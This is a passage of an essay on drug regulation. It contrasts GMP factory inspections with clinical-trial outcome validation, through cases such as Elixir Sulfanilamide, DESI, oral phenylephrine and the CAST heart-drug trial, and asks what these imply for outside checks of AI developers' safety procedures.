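# Drug factory inspections, clinical trials and the checking of AI safety procedures

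## What drug factory inspections and clinical trials each check

Drug regulators check a medicine in two separate ways. Their inspectors visit factories to see whether the maker produces the medicine as specified, under legally binding rules known as Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP). An inspection can establish *process conformity*, meaning that the maker followed the agreed procedure. Regulators also review the results of clinical trials, which are experiments on people, to judge whether the specified medicine works and is acceptably safe. A trial can provide *outcome validation*, meaning evidence that following the procedure, or using the product, brings about the desired result. Some proposals for artificial intelligence would have outsiders confirm that a developer followed agreed safety steps, but it is much less clear what the equivalent of a clinical trial would be.

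### Two poisonings

In the United States both halves of the system grew out of mass poisonings, and the two cases went wrong in opposite ways.

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide. Patients had for some time safely taken the drug as tablets and powder to treat streptococcal infections. According to Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that sulfanilamide dissolves in diethylene glycol. The company's control laboratory approved the mixture after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". Nobody tested the liquid for toxicity, and no law required it. Diethylene glycol is a poison that destroys the kidneys. More than 100 people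 in 15 states died that autumn; Akst, in *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, puts the toll at 71 adults and 34 children.

The bottles held what the recipe called for, which Global Health NOW's *Elixir Sulfanilamide* gives as 72 per cent diethylene glycol, 16 per cent water and 10 per cent sulfanilamide, with a little raspberry extract, sweetener and colouring. The firm's owner, Samuel Massengill, said in his defence that "there was no error in the manufacture of the product." That was probably true, and an inspector who compared the bottles with the recipe would have had nothing to report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had so little legal authority that it seized the stock for misbranding, arguing that the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. Ballentine notes that the agency could not have charged the company with anything if it had called the product a "solution".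 FDA staff and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six caused all the deaths. A few simple tests on animals would have exposed the danger beforehand, as would a search of the medical journals.

The second case came three years later, in December 1940, when a New York firm, the Winthrop Chemical Company, started selling tablets of sulfathiazole, another antibacterial drug, that contained phenobarbital, a sedative. This time the formula was sound, but the tablets did not match it. In *God, Motherhood and the Flag*, a history of the manufacturing rules, the FDA's historian Junod (2004) counts over 300 people killed or injured. The death toll is less certain. US Deadly Events' compilation of older accounts, *1941 — Sulfathiazole Winthrop Poisoning*, includes one that gives at least 82 deaths and blames an error during tabletting. Swann (1999), in *The 1941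 Sulfathiazole Disaster and the Birth of Good Manufacturing Practices*, reports that FDA investigators found numerous weaknesses in the plant's controls and serious irregularities in the company's attempted recall. Further trials of sulfathiazole would not have helped these patients, because sulfathiazole did not cause the harm.

After the Elixir deaths, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required makers of new drugs to show that the drugs were safe, though not yet that they worked, and to have "adequate" manufacturing methods, facilities and controls. The law therefore formally covered both questions when Winthrop's tablets went on sale, but "adequate" had little specific meaning. Junod writes that the FDA added a first set of questions to the drug application, to guide makers in judging their own controls, only after the sulfathiazole poisonings. The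 agency also imposed detailed controls on sulfathiazole production at Winthrop and across the industry, and Swann traces the production standards for all later pharmaceuticals to that step. By the 1950s FDA inspectors were responsible for confirming that makers used the controls described in their approved applications, which is almost purely a check of process conformity. In 1962 Congress added GMP to the statute by name, in the same law that first required proof that drugs work.

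### What an inspector looks at

The U.S. Code now treats a drug as adulterated if the maker's methods, facilities or controls fall short of current good manufacturing practice. Under the Code, that practice must ensure that the drug meets the Act's safety requirements and has the identity, strength, quality and purity "which it purports or is represented to possess". Identity means the right substance, strength means the right amount of it, and purity means that nothing is present that shouldn't be. Quality covers other properties, such as whether a tablet dissolves as it should. The standard for all four is the maker's description of the product, so a tablet that matches a bad description meets it.

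Adulteration in this sense describes the factory more than the drug. The FDA explains in *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* that a drug made in breach of the rules does not necessarily have anything wrong with it, and that it usually advises patients to keep taking such a drug. The rules cover the sources of raw materials, the calibration of equipment, the training of staff, the investigation of problems and the reliability of the testing laboratory.

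Testing the finished tablets is not enough, because testing destroys them and makers therefore test few. The FDA gives the example of testing 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, a batch being a quantity made in one run and meant to be uniform. If one tablet in a thousand is contaminated, the batch contains 2,000 bad tablets, yet a random sample of 100 has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999^100) of including none of them. Even if one tablet in a hundred were bad, the sample would miss all 20,000 more than a third of the time. Chemists also tend to find only what they test for, so measuring how much sulfathiazole a tablet contains may not reveal that it also contains a sedative. The alternative is to control every step of manufacturing, so that the untested tablets come out like the tested ones.

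FDA officials debated this in the years after 1962. The agency then certified antibiotics individually, and one official wanted to extend certification to every drug. His colleague Al Barnard, whose recollections Junod quotes, told him that certification was no better than any other system at guaranteeing a perfect drug supply. Barnard wanted inspectors to stay in a plant long enough to learn "whether or not the process was one that could be consistently repeated". His idea became the Intensified Drug Inspection Program, in which some inspections lasted nearly a year. One of the program's coordinators later thought it worthwhile but overdone, because inspectors spent too much time looking for trivial faults in firms that were already acceptable.

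Much of what inspectors examine is paperwork. In the FDA's 1978 revision of the rules, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, the commissioner explained that the rules mostly specify what a manufacturer must achieve and leave open how. Firms must still write down their procedures, because key employees may be absent without warning and less experienced ones may have to stand in for them. Where a step depends on human judgement, a second employee has to check the first, but only "to verify that the procedure or work was performed". Some smaller firms objected that the revised rules would add costs without improving the drugs. The commissioner disagreed, having considered whether each provision would affect product quality, whether it reflected existing industry practice, and whether its benefits appeared to outweigh its costs. His support for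 the procedures was therefore expert judgement, which is weaker than the support the law by then required for the drugs themselves.

The FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance* sets out a fixed series of steps for an inspection. Each year the agency ranks plants by risk to decide which to visit, and it can also inspect a plant at any time if it has specific grounds for concern. On site, investigators compare the procedures and production records with the work they see. If they see problems, they list them on Form FDA 483 at the end of the visit. This is not yet a finding that the company broke the rules, and the company generally has 15 business days to reply. The investigator then writes an establishment inspection report, which explains the observations and documents the evidence for them. The investigator also proposes a classification, but the responsible FDA centre or compliance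 unit makes the final decision, taking into account the company's reply, the technical standards and the possible harm to patients. The agency aims to finish within 90 days.

There are three classifications. "No action indicated" means that the plant's compliance is acceptable. "Voluntary action indicated" means that investigators found objectionable conditions but the agency trusts the company to fix them itself. "Official action indicated" means that compliance is unacceptable. The FDA may then refuse to approve any pending drug application that names the plant, and it generally lifts the classification only after a second visit confirms the repairs. It can also publish a warning letter, stop imports from the plant, or have the Department of Justice ask a court to shut the plant down. A company cannot avoid these measures by keeping inspectors out, because under the U.S. Code a drug counts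 as adulterated if its maker delays, limits or refuses an inspection.

More than 90 per cent of inspections end with an acceptable result. That figure measures how well plants are run, not what share of their medicines help patients. A plant that made an ineffective pill with perfect consistency would pass. The FDA writes that GMP helps to assure the safety and efficacy of drugs, where efficacy means whether a drug produces its claimed effect. This is true only if someone has already shown that the drug, as specified, is safe and effective.

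### What a trial measures

Showing that a drug works is hard because people who take a medicine often get better for other reasons. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010) lists three: the disease changes course on its own, patients improve because they believe in the treatment (the placebo effect), and observers tend to see the result they hope for. Clinical trials are designed to separate the drug's effect from these.

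Testing in people usually goes through three phases, which may overlap. *Phases of an investigation*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), describes each. In phase 1, some 20 to 80 volunteers or patients take the drug under close watch to show how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 consists of controlled studies in patients who have the disease, usually no more than several hundred, and gives the first proper evidence of whether the drug works. Phase 3 includes several hundred to several thousand people and must provide enough information to weigh benefits against risks and to write the label.

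The most important part of a controlled trial is the control group, the people researchers compare with those who get the treatment being tested. Its members may receive a placebo, a different dose, an established treatment or nothing. Occasionally researchers use records of past patients instead, mostly for diseases with a predictably poor outcome. The choice of control affects how researchers can interpret the result. If a new drug performs as well as an established one, both may have worked or neither may have, and researchers need evidence from outside the trial to tell which.

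Randomisation assigns patients to groups by chance, so that sicker or older patients are not concentrated in one group. Blinding keeps patients, doctors or both from knowing who is getting which treatment. The endpoint is the outcome researchers choose in advance to measure. The FDA prefers endpoints that capture how patients feel, function or survive, such as survival time or the rate of heart attacks. It also accepts some surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as laboratory values, used in place of those outcomes. Researchers also fix their method of analysis beforehand, because anyone who chooses it after seeing the data can usually find a favourable result.

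To approve a drug, the FDA must find "substantial evidence" that it works and conclude that its benefits outweigh its risks, since every drug has adverse effects. The statute defines substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug will have its claimed effect when used as labelled. For decades the FDA usually took this to mean two such trials. Prasad and Makary, who were both FDA officials at the time, explain the statistical reason in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026). By the usual convention, a trial of a substance that does nothing has a 2.5 per cent chance of favouring it by luck. The chance that two independent trials both favour it is about 0.06 per cent.

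They nevertheless announced that one trial, together with confirmatory evidence, would become the default. Under the FDA's June draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), confirmatory evidence may come from trials in a related disease, from similar drugs or from knowledge of how the drug acts. The statute has allowed the single-trial route for years and has not changed, as the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the most common number of studies behind a novel drug's approval was one from 2017 onwards, well before the announcement.

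Whether this weakens the standard depends on how good the confirmatory evidence is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and that a trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time. One trial of each candidate would pick out 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones, so roughly a fifth of the successes would be false. A second trial would reduce the useless drugs to less than one, but would also reject nine good ones. If other evidence had already narrowed the field so that half the candidates worked, a single trial of each would pick out 450 good drugs and 12 or 13 useless ones, a false share of under 3 per cent. The FDA likewise warns that where little is known about a disease or a drug's mechanism, one trial at the usual threshold may not be enough. Prasad and Makary add that a poor control group or a dubious endpoint will mislead in four trials as easily as in one. That is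 true, but it is an argument for better trials, not for fewer. Kaplan is more concerned about what the decline in studies means for the strength of the evidence on both safety and effectiveness.

Outcome validation, then, comes in degrees, and regulators can raise or lower the bar without touching a line of the factory rules.

### Why a trial result needs the factory

A clause in the trial regulations connects the two systems. For a trial to count towards approval, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the test drug to be standardised in identity, strength, quality, purity and dosage form, because the results would otherwise mean little. The first four are the properties that GMP protects. The clause was still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations.

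The reason is that a trial, taken strictly, is evidence about tablets that no longer exist, because the participants swallowed them. A patient who fills a prescription years later can rely on the result only through an argument with two premises:

1. A product made to this specification helped patients in the trial.
2. The batch in the pharmacy meets the same specification.

Together, these two premises make it likely that the batch will help similar patients. Massengill's customers had the equivalent of the second premise but not the first, because the bottles matched a specification that nobody had tested, even on animals. Winthrop's customers had reasonable grounds for the first, from experience with sulfathiazole, but lacked the second.

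Generic drugs show how heavily regulators can rely on the second premise. A company that wants to sell a copy of an approved drug does not normally repeat the trials. It files an abbreviated application instead. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA will refuse the application if the company has not shown that the copy has the same active ingredient, strength and dosage form as the original, and that it is bioequivalent, which roughly means that it delivers the ingredient into the body at the same rate and to the same extent. The FDA will also refuse it if the plant's controls are inadequate to preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. Practically all the evidence that the copy works therefore comes from trials of another company's product, and it applies to the copy because the two drugs match in these ways.

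Even a drug's original maker has to work to show that its product stays the same. The FDA notes that the batches behind an application are often smaller than commercial ones, so after approval a maker may have to scale up its process and then validate it, which means showing that the larger process still reliably gives the same product. This effort is worthwhile because one set of trials can serve every later batch. But inspections, however many a plant passes, provide no evidence about whether the drug works.

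### The claim, and two ways to read it

AI developers already write safety procedures, such as tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release. Under *procedural verification*, an outside party would check that a developer followed agreed steps in training or testing a model. Some proposals would extend such checks across borders. Like a plant inspection, this would involve written procedures, records and a visiting outsider who reports on conformity, but its likeness to the rest of drug regulation is harder to see. Computers copy a finished model exactly, so bad batches are hardly a problem, but a developer's next model may behave quite differently even if the developer follows the same steps. The missing premise would therefore have to be that models which go through the procedure turn out safer than models which do not. If nobody has established that, a developer who passes the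 check may, like Massengill, truthfully report no error in the manufacture of an unsafe product.

This suggests that checking AI safety procedures can play the role that good manufacturing practice (GMP) inspections play for drugs only once there is also a way to validate outcomes, as clinical trials do. This claim can be tested against the regulatory record. It could mean only that, without outcome validation, passing a procedural check provides little evidence about whether a model is safe. A stronger reading is that procedural checks are not worth doing at all until outcomes can be validated.

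The Elixir case supports the weaker reading but not the stronger one. The Winthrop case, if anything, counts against the stronger one. In 1940 no statute required proof that sulfathiazole worked, yet better controls would have kept phenobarbital, a sedative, out of the tablets. A defender of the stronger reading could reply that doctors had plenty of informal evidence about sulfathiazole, and that nobody needs a trial to know that phenobarbital does not belong in it. That reply is fair, but accepting it means granting that some procedural steps prevent harm in a way everyone understands, so checking them is useful before any formal study of outcomes. The reply has more force for steps that rest on little more than the hope that they help.

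The two readings also call for different evidence. The weaker one is about what can be inferred from a pass, and a single clear case of a conforming but harmful product is strong evidence for it. The stronger one is about whether a check does more good than harm. Even if a pass proves little, a check might be worth having because it catches cheating or forces a developer to keep records that someone can later compare with outcomes. It might also do harm through *false assurance*, when people trust a product more, and expose themselves to it more, because it passed a check that does not show safety. Which effect is larger depends on how companies, regulators and the public behave once a check is in place, and that cannot be worked out from the logic of trials and inspections alone.

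## What outcome tests found in drugs that were already on sale

The United States controlled how companies made medicines for decades before it required proof that the medicines worked. That history gives some evidence on whether checking that people follow a procedure is worthwhile when nobody has tested whether the procedure works. Officials and researchers several times examined drugs that had been on sale for years, and many of those drugs did badly.

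### Manufacturing controls came first

Federal control of drug making began with vaccines and sera (antibody-rich fluids taken from blood). In 1902, as Junod recounts, Congress required each plant that made them to hold its own licence, to protect the public from dangerous contamination. The 1938 Act extended manufacturing controls to new drugs in general and also required evidence of safety. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, a set of posters on the agency's history, an application under that Act took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened.

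The agency expected proof that a new drug worked if it was for a deadly condition that already had an effective treatment, because officials considered it unsafe to give patients a worthless drug in place of a proven one. For any other drug, the maker needed to show only that the drug was safe and its factory adequate.

The legal requirement to prove that a drug works grew out of hearings on the drug industry that Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959 because he was concerned about prices and patents. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in other countries were taking for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, refused to approve it because the clinical evidence was thin and included too little on long-term toxicity. By the autumn of 1961 foreign health officials had linked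 the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children. Merrell had meanwhile given it to nearly 20,000 Americans, and the FDA identified 17 affected births in the country. Thalidomide worked as a sedative and faulty manufacturing hadn't caused the birth defects, so neither proof of efficacy nor GMP would obviously have prevented them. Congress nevertheless adopted both requirements in October 1962, and dropped Kefauver's price controls.

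The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) puts the two requirements in consecutive sections. Section 101, the GMP clause, requires a maker's facilities and controls to be "operated or administered in conformity with current good manufacturing practice". Section 102 requires the government to refuse a drug that lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness. Both sections hold a drug to its maker's claims. Under Section 101 the product must have the characteristics its maker claims for it, and under Section 102 it must have the effect in patients that "it purports or is represented to have".

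Under the Act, the government can withdraw approval because of inadequate factory controls only after it has given written notice and the company has had a reasonable time to correct them. The company gets no such period when new information shows that evidence of effectiveness is lacking, presumably because it can fix a factory but can't make an ineffective drug work. The Act also requires makers to keep records of clinical experience with their drugs and report it. This is a procedural duty that inspectors can check, but its purpose is to supply new evidence about outcomes.

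The law therefore required manufacturing controls 24 years before it required proof of efficacy for ordinary drugs, and 60 years before for vaccines. This is only modest evidence against the stronger reading of the claim, because it shows that legislators thought the controls worthwhile, and they could have been wrong. Winthrop's tablets provide a better argument, that keeping contamination out is useful even if nobody has tested whether the drug works. But getting the dose exactly right, or making sure that a tablet dissolves on time, helps a patient mainly if the drug works. How useful those controls were before 1962 depends on how many of the drugs worked, which nobody had counted at the time.

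### The early years of GMP

In the 1950s, FDA inspectors already had strong incentives to find faults. Arthur Beebe, an FDA regional director quoted by Junod, said that an inspector who came back from a two-week trip without one or two seizures attracted suspicion. He remembered only occasional trouble with labels, potency, cross-contamination or sterility at the large drug companies in those years, and thought that "the big drug problems came much later on after GMP's were promulgated." It seems more likely that the new rules gave inspectors more to look for and companies more to get wrong than that factories had become worse.

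So many companies struggled with the rules that the FDA began the intensive inspections described earlier. One former official said their purpose was to stay in a plant until it complied, or until it clearly could not and the agency could close it down. Beebe helped develop the first case in which a court issued an injunction solely for GMP violations. The company made more than 160 drugs and could not distribute any of them until it showed that it was following the rules. Gerald Vince, the inspector who coordinated the intensive programme, helped bring the first seizure of a drug solely for GMP violations, which the courts also upheld.

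Paul Hile, a former associate commissioner, thought in hindsight that the campaign had changed the agency's role. The FDA had previously left companies to work out what the law required, but now it was "telling them how to run their business." It did not always know enough to do so. Vince admitted that he had understood almost nothing about the automated laboratory instruments then arriving in drug plants. The agency sent some of its laboratory staff on inspections to help, then largely neglected the practice for about twenty years. Beebe complained of colleagues who saw everything in black and white and used no judgement.

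Richard Williams left the FDA in 1962 to join the drug company Richardson-Merrell, where he saw inspections from the company's side. He found many inspectors poorly trained and unable to answer his questions about the rules. He still wanted strict enforcement, because his company was trying to comply and he hoped its competitors would have to as well. He had no doubt that GMP made drugs more reliable, but he admitted that he might think so only because he knew the rules so well and the good companies had managed to adapt to them.

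That warning applies to all of this testimony, which comes from people who ran the system or worked under it and judged success by whether plants complied. Their opinion that the rules improved drugs deserves some weight, but none of them says how many patients were spared harm. They also could not have known at the time how many of the drugs made in those plants helped patients.

### The review of drugs approved before 1962

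The 1962 law also applied to drugs that companies had brought to market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. About 4,000 of these were still on sale. In June 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence on whether they worked. Thirty panels of six experts read what companies had submitted and rated the drugs as effective, ineffective or somewhere in between. They finished in June 1969, after covering about 3,400 formulations with some 16,000 approved uses. The FDA then had to turn the ratings into legal decisions, a process known as Drug Efficacy Study Implementation, or DESI.

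The FDA's history gives three results, which are easy to confuse because each counts something different:

| What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Drugs that the panels rated effective for every one of their claimed uses | 12 per cent |
| Claimed uses that the panels rated as less than effective | 40 per cent |
| Drugs from 1938 to 1962 that the FDA finally judged ineffective | About one-third |

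Only 12 per cent of the drugs earned a full rating on every claimed use, but many of the rest worked for something, and their makers had claimed too much. The average formulation had nearly five claimed uses. If each use had an independent 60 per cent chance of a full rating, a drug with five uses would earn one on all five only about 8 per cent of the time. The 40 per cent figure is about uses, although one of the FDA's posters applies it to drugs.

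The final figure is the most useful here because it concerns whether a drug should have been on the market at all. It also took the longest to produce. By 1984 the FDA had completed 98 per cent of the programme, after analysing further data, designing trials where necessary and fighting companies in hearings and in court. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, which explains the procedure, gives the formal category for "ineffective" drugs as those "lacking substantial evidence of effectiveness". The panels mostly read old files and did not run a new trial of each drug, so some drugs in the failing third may have had a modest effect that nobody had demonstrated properly.

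A few cases are still open, including those on extended-release nitroglycerin capsules and tablets, and on Donnatal, which contains a barbiturate. FDA policy allows companies to keep selling a drug while its case remains open. On 27 May 2026, more than 63 years after the law passed, the agency published a final decision on tablets that combine oestrogens with androgens, under a docket originally numbered in 1976. The review also covered an even larger number of products that had entered the market without approval, as copies or close relatives of the approved ones.

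DESI supports the weaker reading of the claim, that without outcome validation, passing a procedural check is little evidence that a product does what people want. A patient in 1960 who knew that a factory was in good order would still not have known whether its drug was among the third that failed. But DESI did not test GMP directly, because companies had won approval for these drugs under the looser 1938 requirement of "adequate" controls, and full GMP arrived only with the law that started the review. Nobody seems to have compared the panels' ratings with the condition of the plants, so DESI cannot rule out that the worthless drugs came disproportionately from bad factories. Bad manufacturing might also have spoiled the studies of a few drugs that would otherwise have done well.

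On the stronger reading, the same numbers support the opposite conclusion. If a third of the drugs failed, about two-thirds passed, presumably for at least one use each. Controls on the strength and purity of those drugs had been protecting a real benefit for years before anyone confirmed it. For the drugs that failed, the controls could keep out poisons but otherwise ensured only that patients received the correct dose of a drug with no proven effect. Manufacturing checks in 1950 were thus worth having because most of the untested products happened to work. If nine in ten had failed, the same checks would have achieved far less. Drug companies and doctors had chemistry, laboratory studies and experience with patients to guide them, so a field with less evidence could not assume a similar success rate.

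### Oral phenylephrine

A more recent case is phenylephrine, the decongestant in many cold remedies that Americans buy without a prescription, including versions of NyQuil, Advil and Mucinex. The FDA does not approve most of these products individually. Instead, their makers must comply with the FDA's full GMP regulations and follow a monograph, which is an FDA rule that lists the permitted ingredients, doses and label wording for a class of drugs. The review that produced the monographs began in 1972 and, as an FDA timeline shows, grew out of the same 1962 amendments as DESI.

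Phenylephrine had been through a limited outcome check. An expert panel reviewed 14 studies and concluded in 1976 that the drug was safe and effective when taken by mouth, and the FDA formally adopted that conclusion in 1994. Ten of the studies came from one company, Sterling-Winthrop. The studies mainly measured how hard it is to move air through the nose (nasal airway resistance), which is not quite the same as whether people feel less congested. The panel had no clinical data for children under 12 and relied on historical use.

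Three pharmacy researchers, Leslie Hendeles, Randy Hatton and Almut Winterstein, petitioned the FDA in 2007 to raise the adult dose because they thought the existing dose was too weak. The FDA's *Proposed Administrative Order (OTC000036)* (2024) describes an advisory committee meeting that December. The petitioners and an industry group had each pooled the old studies, but only the industry group's analysis supported the original results. FDA statisticians considered neither analysis conclusive because the two had included different studies and the studies were too dissimilar to combine. The committee observed that half the studies were positive and half negative, and that they had fewer than 200 participants in total.

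At the same meeting, the committee heard results from two newer experiments in which Schering-Plough Merck had exposed allergy sufferers to pollen in a controlled room. A single dose of phenylephrine did no better than placebo. Pseudoephedrine, an older decongestant, did relieve congestion, so the test was probably sensitive enough to detect an effect. The committee asked for larger trials. The FDA's *Efficacy of Oral Phenylephrine as a Nasal Decongestant* (2023) describes the three that followed, two by Merck and one by Johnson & Johnson. None showed a benefit, at doses up to four times the standard 10 milligrams. FDA reviewers also re-examined the original 14 studies and found serious problems with their design, conduct and statistics. In September 2023 the advisory committee voted 16 to 0 that the evidence did not support the drug at its permitted dose.

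The drug appears to fail because the body breaks it down before it can act. Less than 1 per cent of a swallowed dose reaches the bloodstream in active form, so a 10-milligram tablet delivers under a tenth of a milligram. No step in GMP would reveal this problem. A chemist testing the tablet at the factory would find that it contained the full 10 milligrams, was correctly labelled and was free of contamination.

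In November 2024 the FDA proposed removing oral phenylephrine from the monograph. The proposal was still not final in late July 2026, when the FDA's *Key Information about Nonprescription, Over-the-Counter (OTC), Oral Phenylephrine* told consumers that companies could keep selling the drug. There is no sign of a final order as of early December, and even one issued this month would not take effect for a year. Jerry Avorn, a Harvard drug policy researcher interviewed in *Should DayQuil be legal?* (Richman, 2026), blames both the industry's resistance and the FDA's repeated failure to get the drug out of pills.

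Following the rules has protected the sellers. Buyers brought nearly a hundred class actions, alleging that companies had sold at least $12 billion of phenylephrine products since 2016, by which time they knew that the drug did not work. In *Yousefzadeh v. Johnson & Johnson Consumer Inc* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit rejected most of the state-law claims because the monograph required the word "decongestant" on the label and the companies had printed it. The court let some claims proceed, including those over "maximum strength", a phrase that the companies had added on their own. Judge Denny Chin acknowledged that the result might seem unfair, but wrote that the fix "must flow not from litigation but from the FDA", as quoted in Stempel's report for Reuters.

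The rule in that case concerned labels, not manufacturing, but the case shows one way a conformity check can do harm. Once compliance becomes a legal defence, companies have less reason to act on poor outcome results, and the public has to wait for the regulator to change the specification. Here the harm was mostly wasted money and untreated congestion. The FDA found very few reports of serious side effects, but noted that people who reported problems had often taken more than the label advised, perhaps because the normal dose did nothing for them.

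Phenylephrine passed outcome validation on the basis of small, flawed studies, and that result stood for decades until better trials corrected it. The correction is a point in favour of outcome testing, but until then anyone who asked whether someone had checked that the drug worked would have been told, truthfully, that someone had.

### The heart drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

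The early studies of phenylephrine were weak. In the late 1980s, cardiologists discovered that even a drug that strongly and repeatably improved what they measured could kill patients.

People who survive a heart attack often have ventricular premature beats, extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs already on the market, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats well, as doctors could confirm with a Holter monitor, a portable device that records heart rhythm. It was natural to expect the drugs to save lives, so the extra beats served as a surrogate endpoint, or stand-in, for survival.

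Nobody had shown that suppressing the beats reduced the risk, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it did. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes a randomised, double-blind study at 27 centres that began enrolling in June 1987, with a target of 4,400 patients. Eligible patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature beats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. The main outcome was sudden cardiac death, and the investigators also counted deaths from any cause.

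In the trial's unusual first stage, every patient tried one or more of three drugs (the third was moricizine) to see whether any of them suppressed the extra beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people had entered this stage by 30 March 1989, and 1,727 of them (75 per cent) had responded to a drug. The investigators then randomly assigned only those who had responded to continue on the drug that had worked for them or to take a placebo. The comparison therefore included only patients for whom a drug had already succeeded by the surrogate measure, and if suppression saved lives, the benefit should have appeared in this group.

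After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebos (3.0 per cent). The relative risk of death was 2.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. For non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, the relative risk was 3.6. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989.

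The final count two years later was slightly larger and no better. NEJM Journal Watch gives the totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, which reproduces the abstract of the final report, divides them by cause:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
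|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

This is roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated for ten months. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from arrhythmia to begin with. The investigators could not explain it. They found no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure, angina, repeat heart attacks or other non-fatal problems, so doctors had little warning that a patient was in danger.

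Ordinary practice would probably not have revealed the harm either. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect to lose one or two of them in ten months on the drugs, and perhaps one without them. Heart attack survivors sometimes die anyway, so each death would have looked like a result of the disease. The doctor would have had no placebo group for comparison, and the Holter readings would have suggested that the drugs were working.

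The investigators continued the trial as CAST-II with moricizine, which fewer patients had been taking. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they changed the entry rules to attract patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, who had more to gain. In August 1991 they also stopped CAST-II early because of excess deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should abandon treatment aimed solely at suppressing mild arrhythmias like those in the trial after a heart attack.

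The treatment had looked sound because premature beats predict death and the drugs suppress premature beats. CAST disproved neither fact, but together they did not show that the drugs prevent death. A measurement can predict an outcome without causing it, as grey hair predicts heart disease, and then changing the measurement does not change the outcome. A drug can also have several effects, so suppressing the beats may have helped some patients while another effect of the same drugs killed more. CAST could not separate the two. A surrogate is reliable only if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's overall effect on the outcome, including any harm from side effects. Usually the only way to learn this is to run trials that measure both the surrogate and the outcome.

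Such trials are expensive, and in this one about 37 more people died on encainide and flecainide than would have died at the placebo group's rate. The alternative was for doctors to keep prescribing the drugs to similar patients without finding out whether they were harmful. The investigators wrote in 1989 that they did not know whether the result applied to other kinds of patients. Even a trial that counts deaths can therefore support or rule out a treatment only for people like those who took part.

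The claim that procedural checks also need outcome validation is therefore too loose if any measured result counts. In 1988 a defender of flecainide could have pointed to properly made tablets and to recordings in which the extra beats had disappeared. Both kinds of record could have been accurate, but patients were still dying. An outcome test has to measure the harm itself, or use a substitute already checked against that harm for that kind of treatment. This higher standard makes the stronger reading of the claim harder to defend. Hardly any drug on sale in 1962 had been through a trial as good as CAST, but that would not have justified stopping factory inspections.

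## Dietary supplements, which have manufacturing rules but need no proof of effect

Researchers eventually tested whether the drugs described so far worked. In the United States, a company that sells vitamins, herbal extracts or fish oil capsules must follow federal manufacturing rules, but it can sell them for decades without testing whether they work. Dietary supplements are therefore the closest existing case of GMP without outcome validation.

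### The 1994 law

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 classes supplements as food. The FDA had tried for decades to regulate some of them as drugs or food additives, but the industry and some members of Congress resisted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* (2021). Under the Act, a company can sell a supplement without first getting approval or showing the FDA that it works.

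The law requires slightly more evidence of safety than of effect. It presumes that ingredients on sale before 15 October 1994 are safe, because people had already been using them. A company that wants to use a newer ingredient generally has to notify the FDA 75 days before selling it and explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe. The FDA can object, but the company does not need its approval. To remove a supplement as unsafe, the FDA has to prove that it is dangerous. The agency took ten years to collect enough data to ban ephedra, a source of the stimulant ephedrine.

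A company may not claim that a supplement treats or prevents a disease, but it may say that the product "supports heart health". It is supposed to have evidence for such a claim, but nobody reviews that evidence before the product goes on sale. The company must notify the FDA of the claim within 30 days after sales begin, and the label must say that the FDA has not evaluated it. The agency does not have a complete list of the supplements on the market. In 2019 it estimated that there were at least 50,000 and perhaps more than 80,000.

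### What a maker must specify, test and record

The 1994 Act also allowed the FDA to write manufacturing rules specifically for supplements. The industry had asked for these because the rules for ordinary food did not suit its products. The FDA issued them in 2007 as Part 111 of its regulations, and the core rules are in the eCFR's *Requirement to Establish a Production and Process Control System*.

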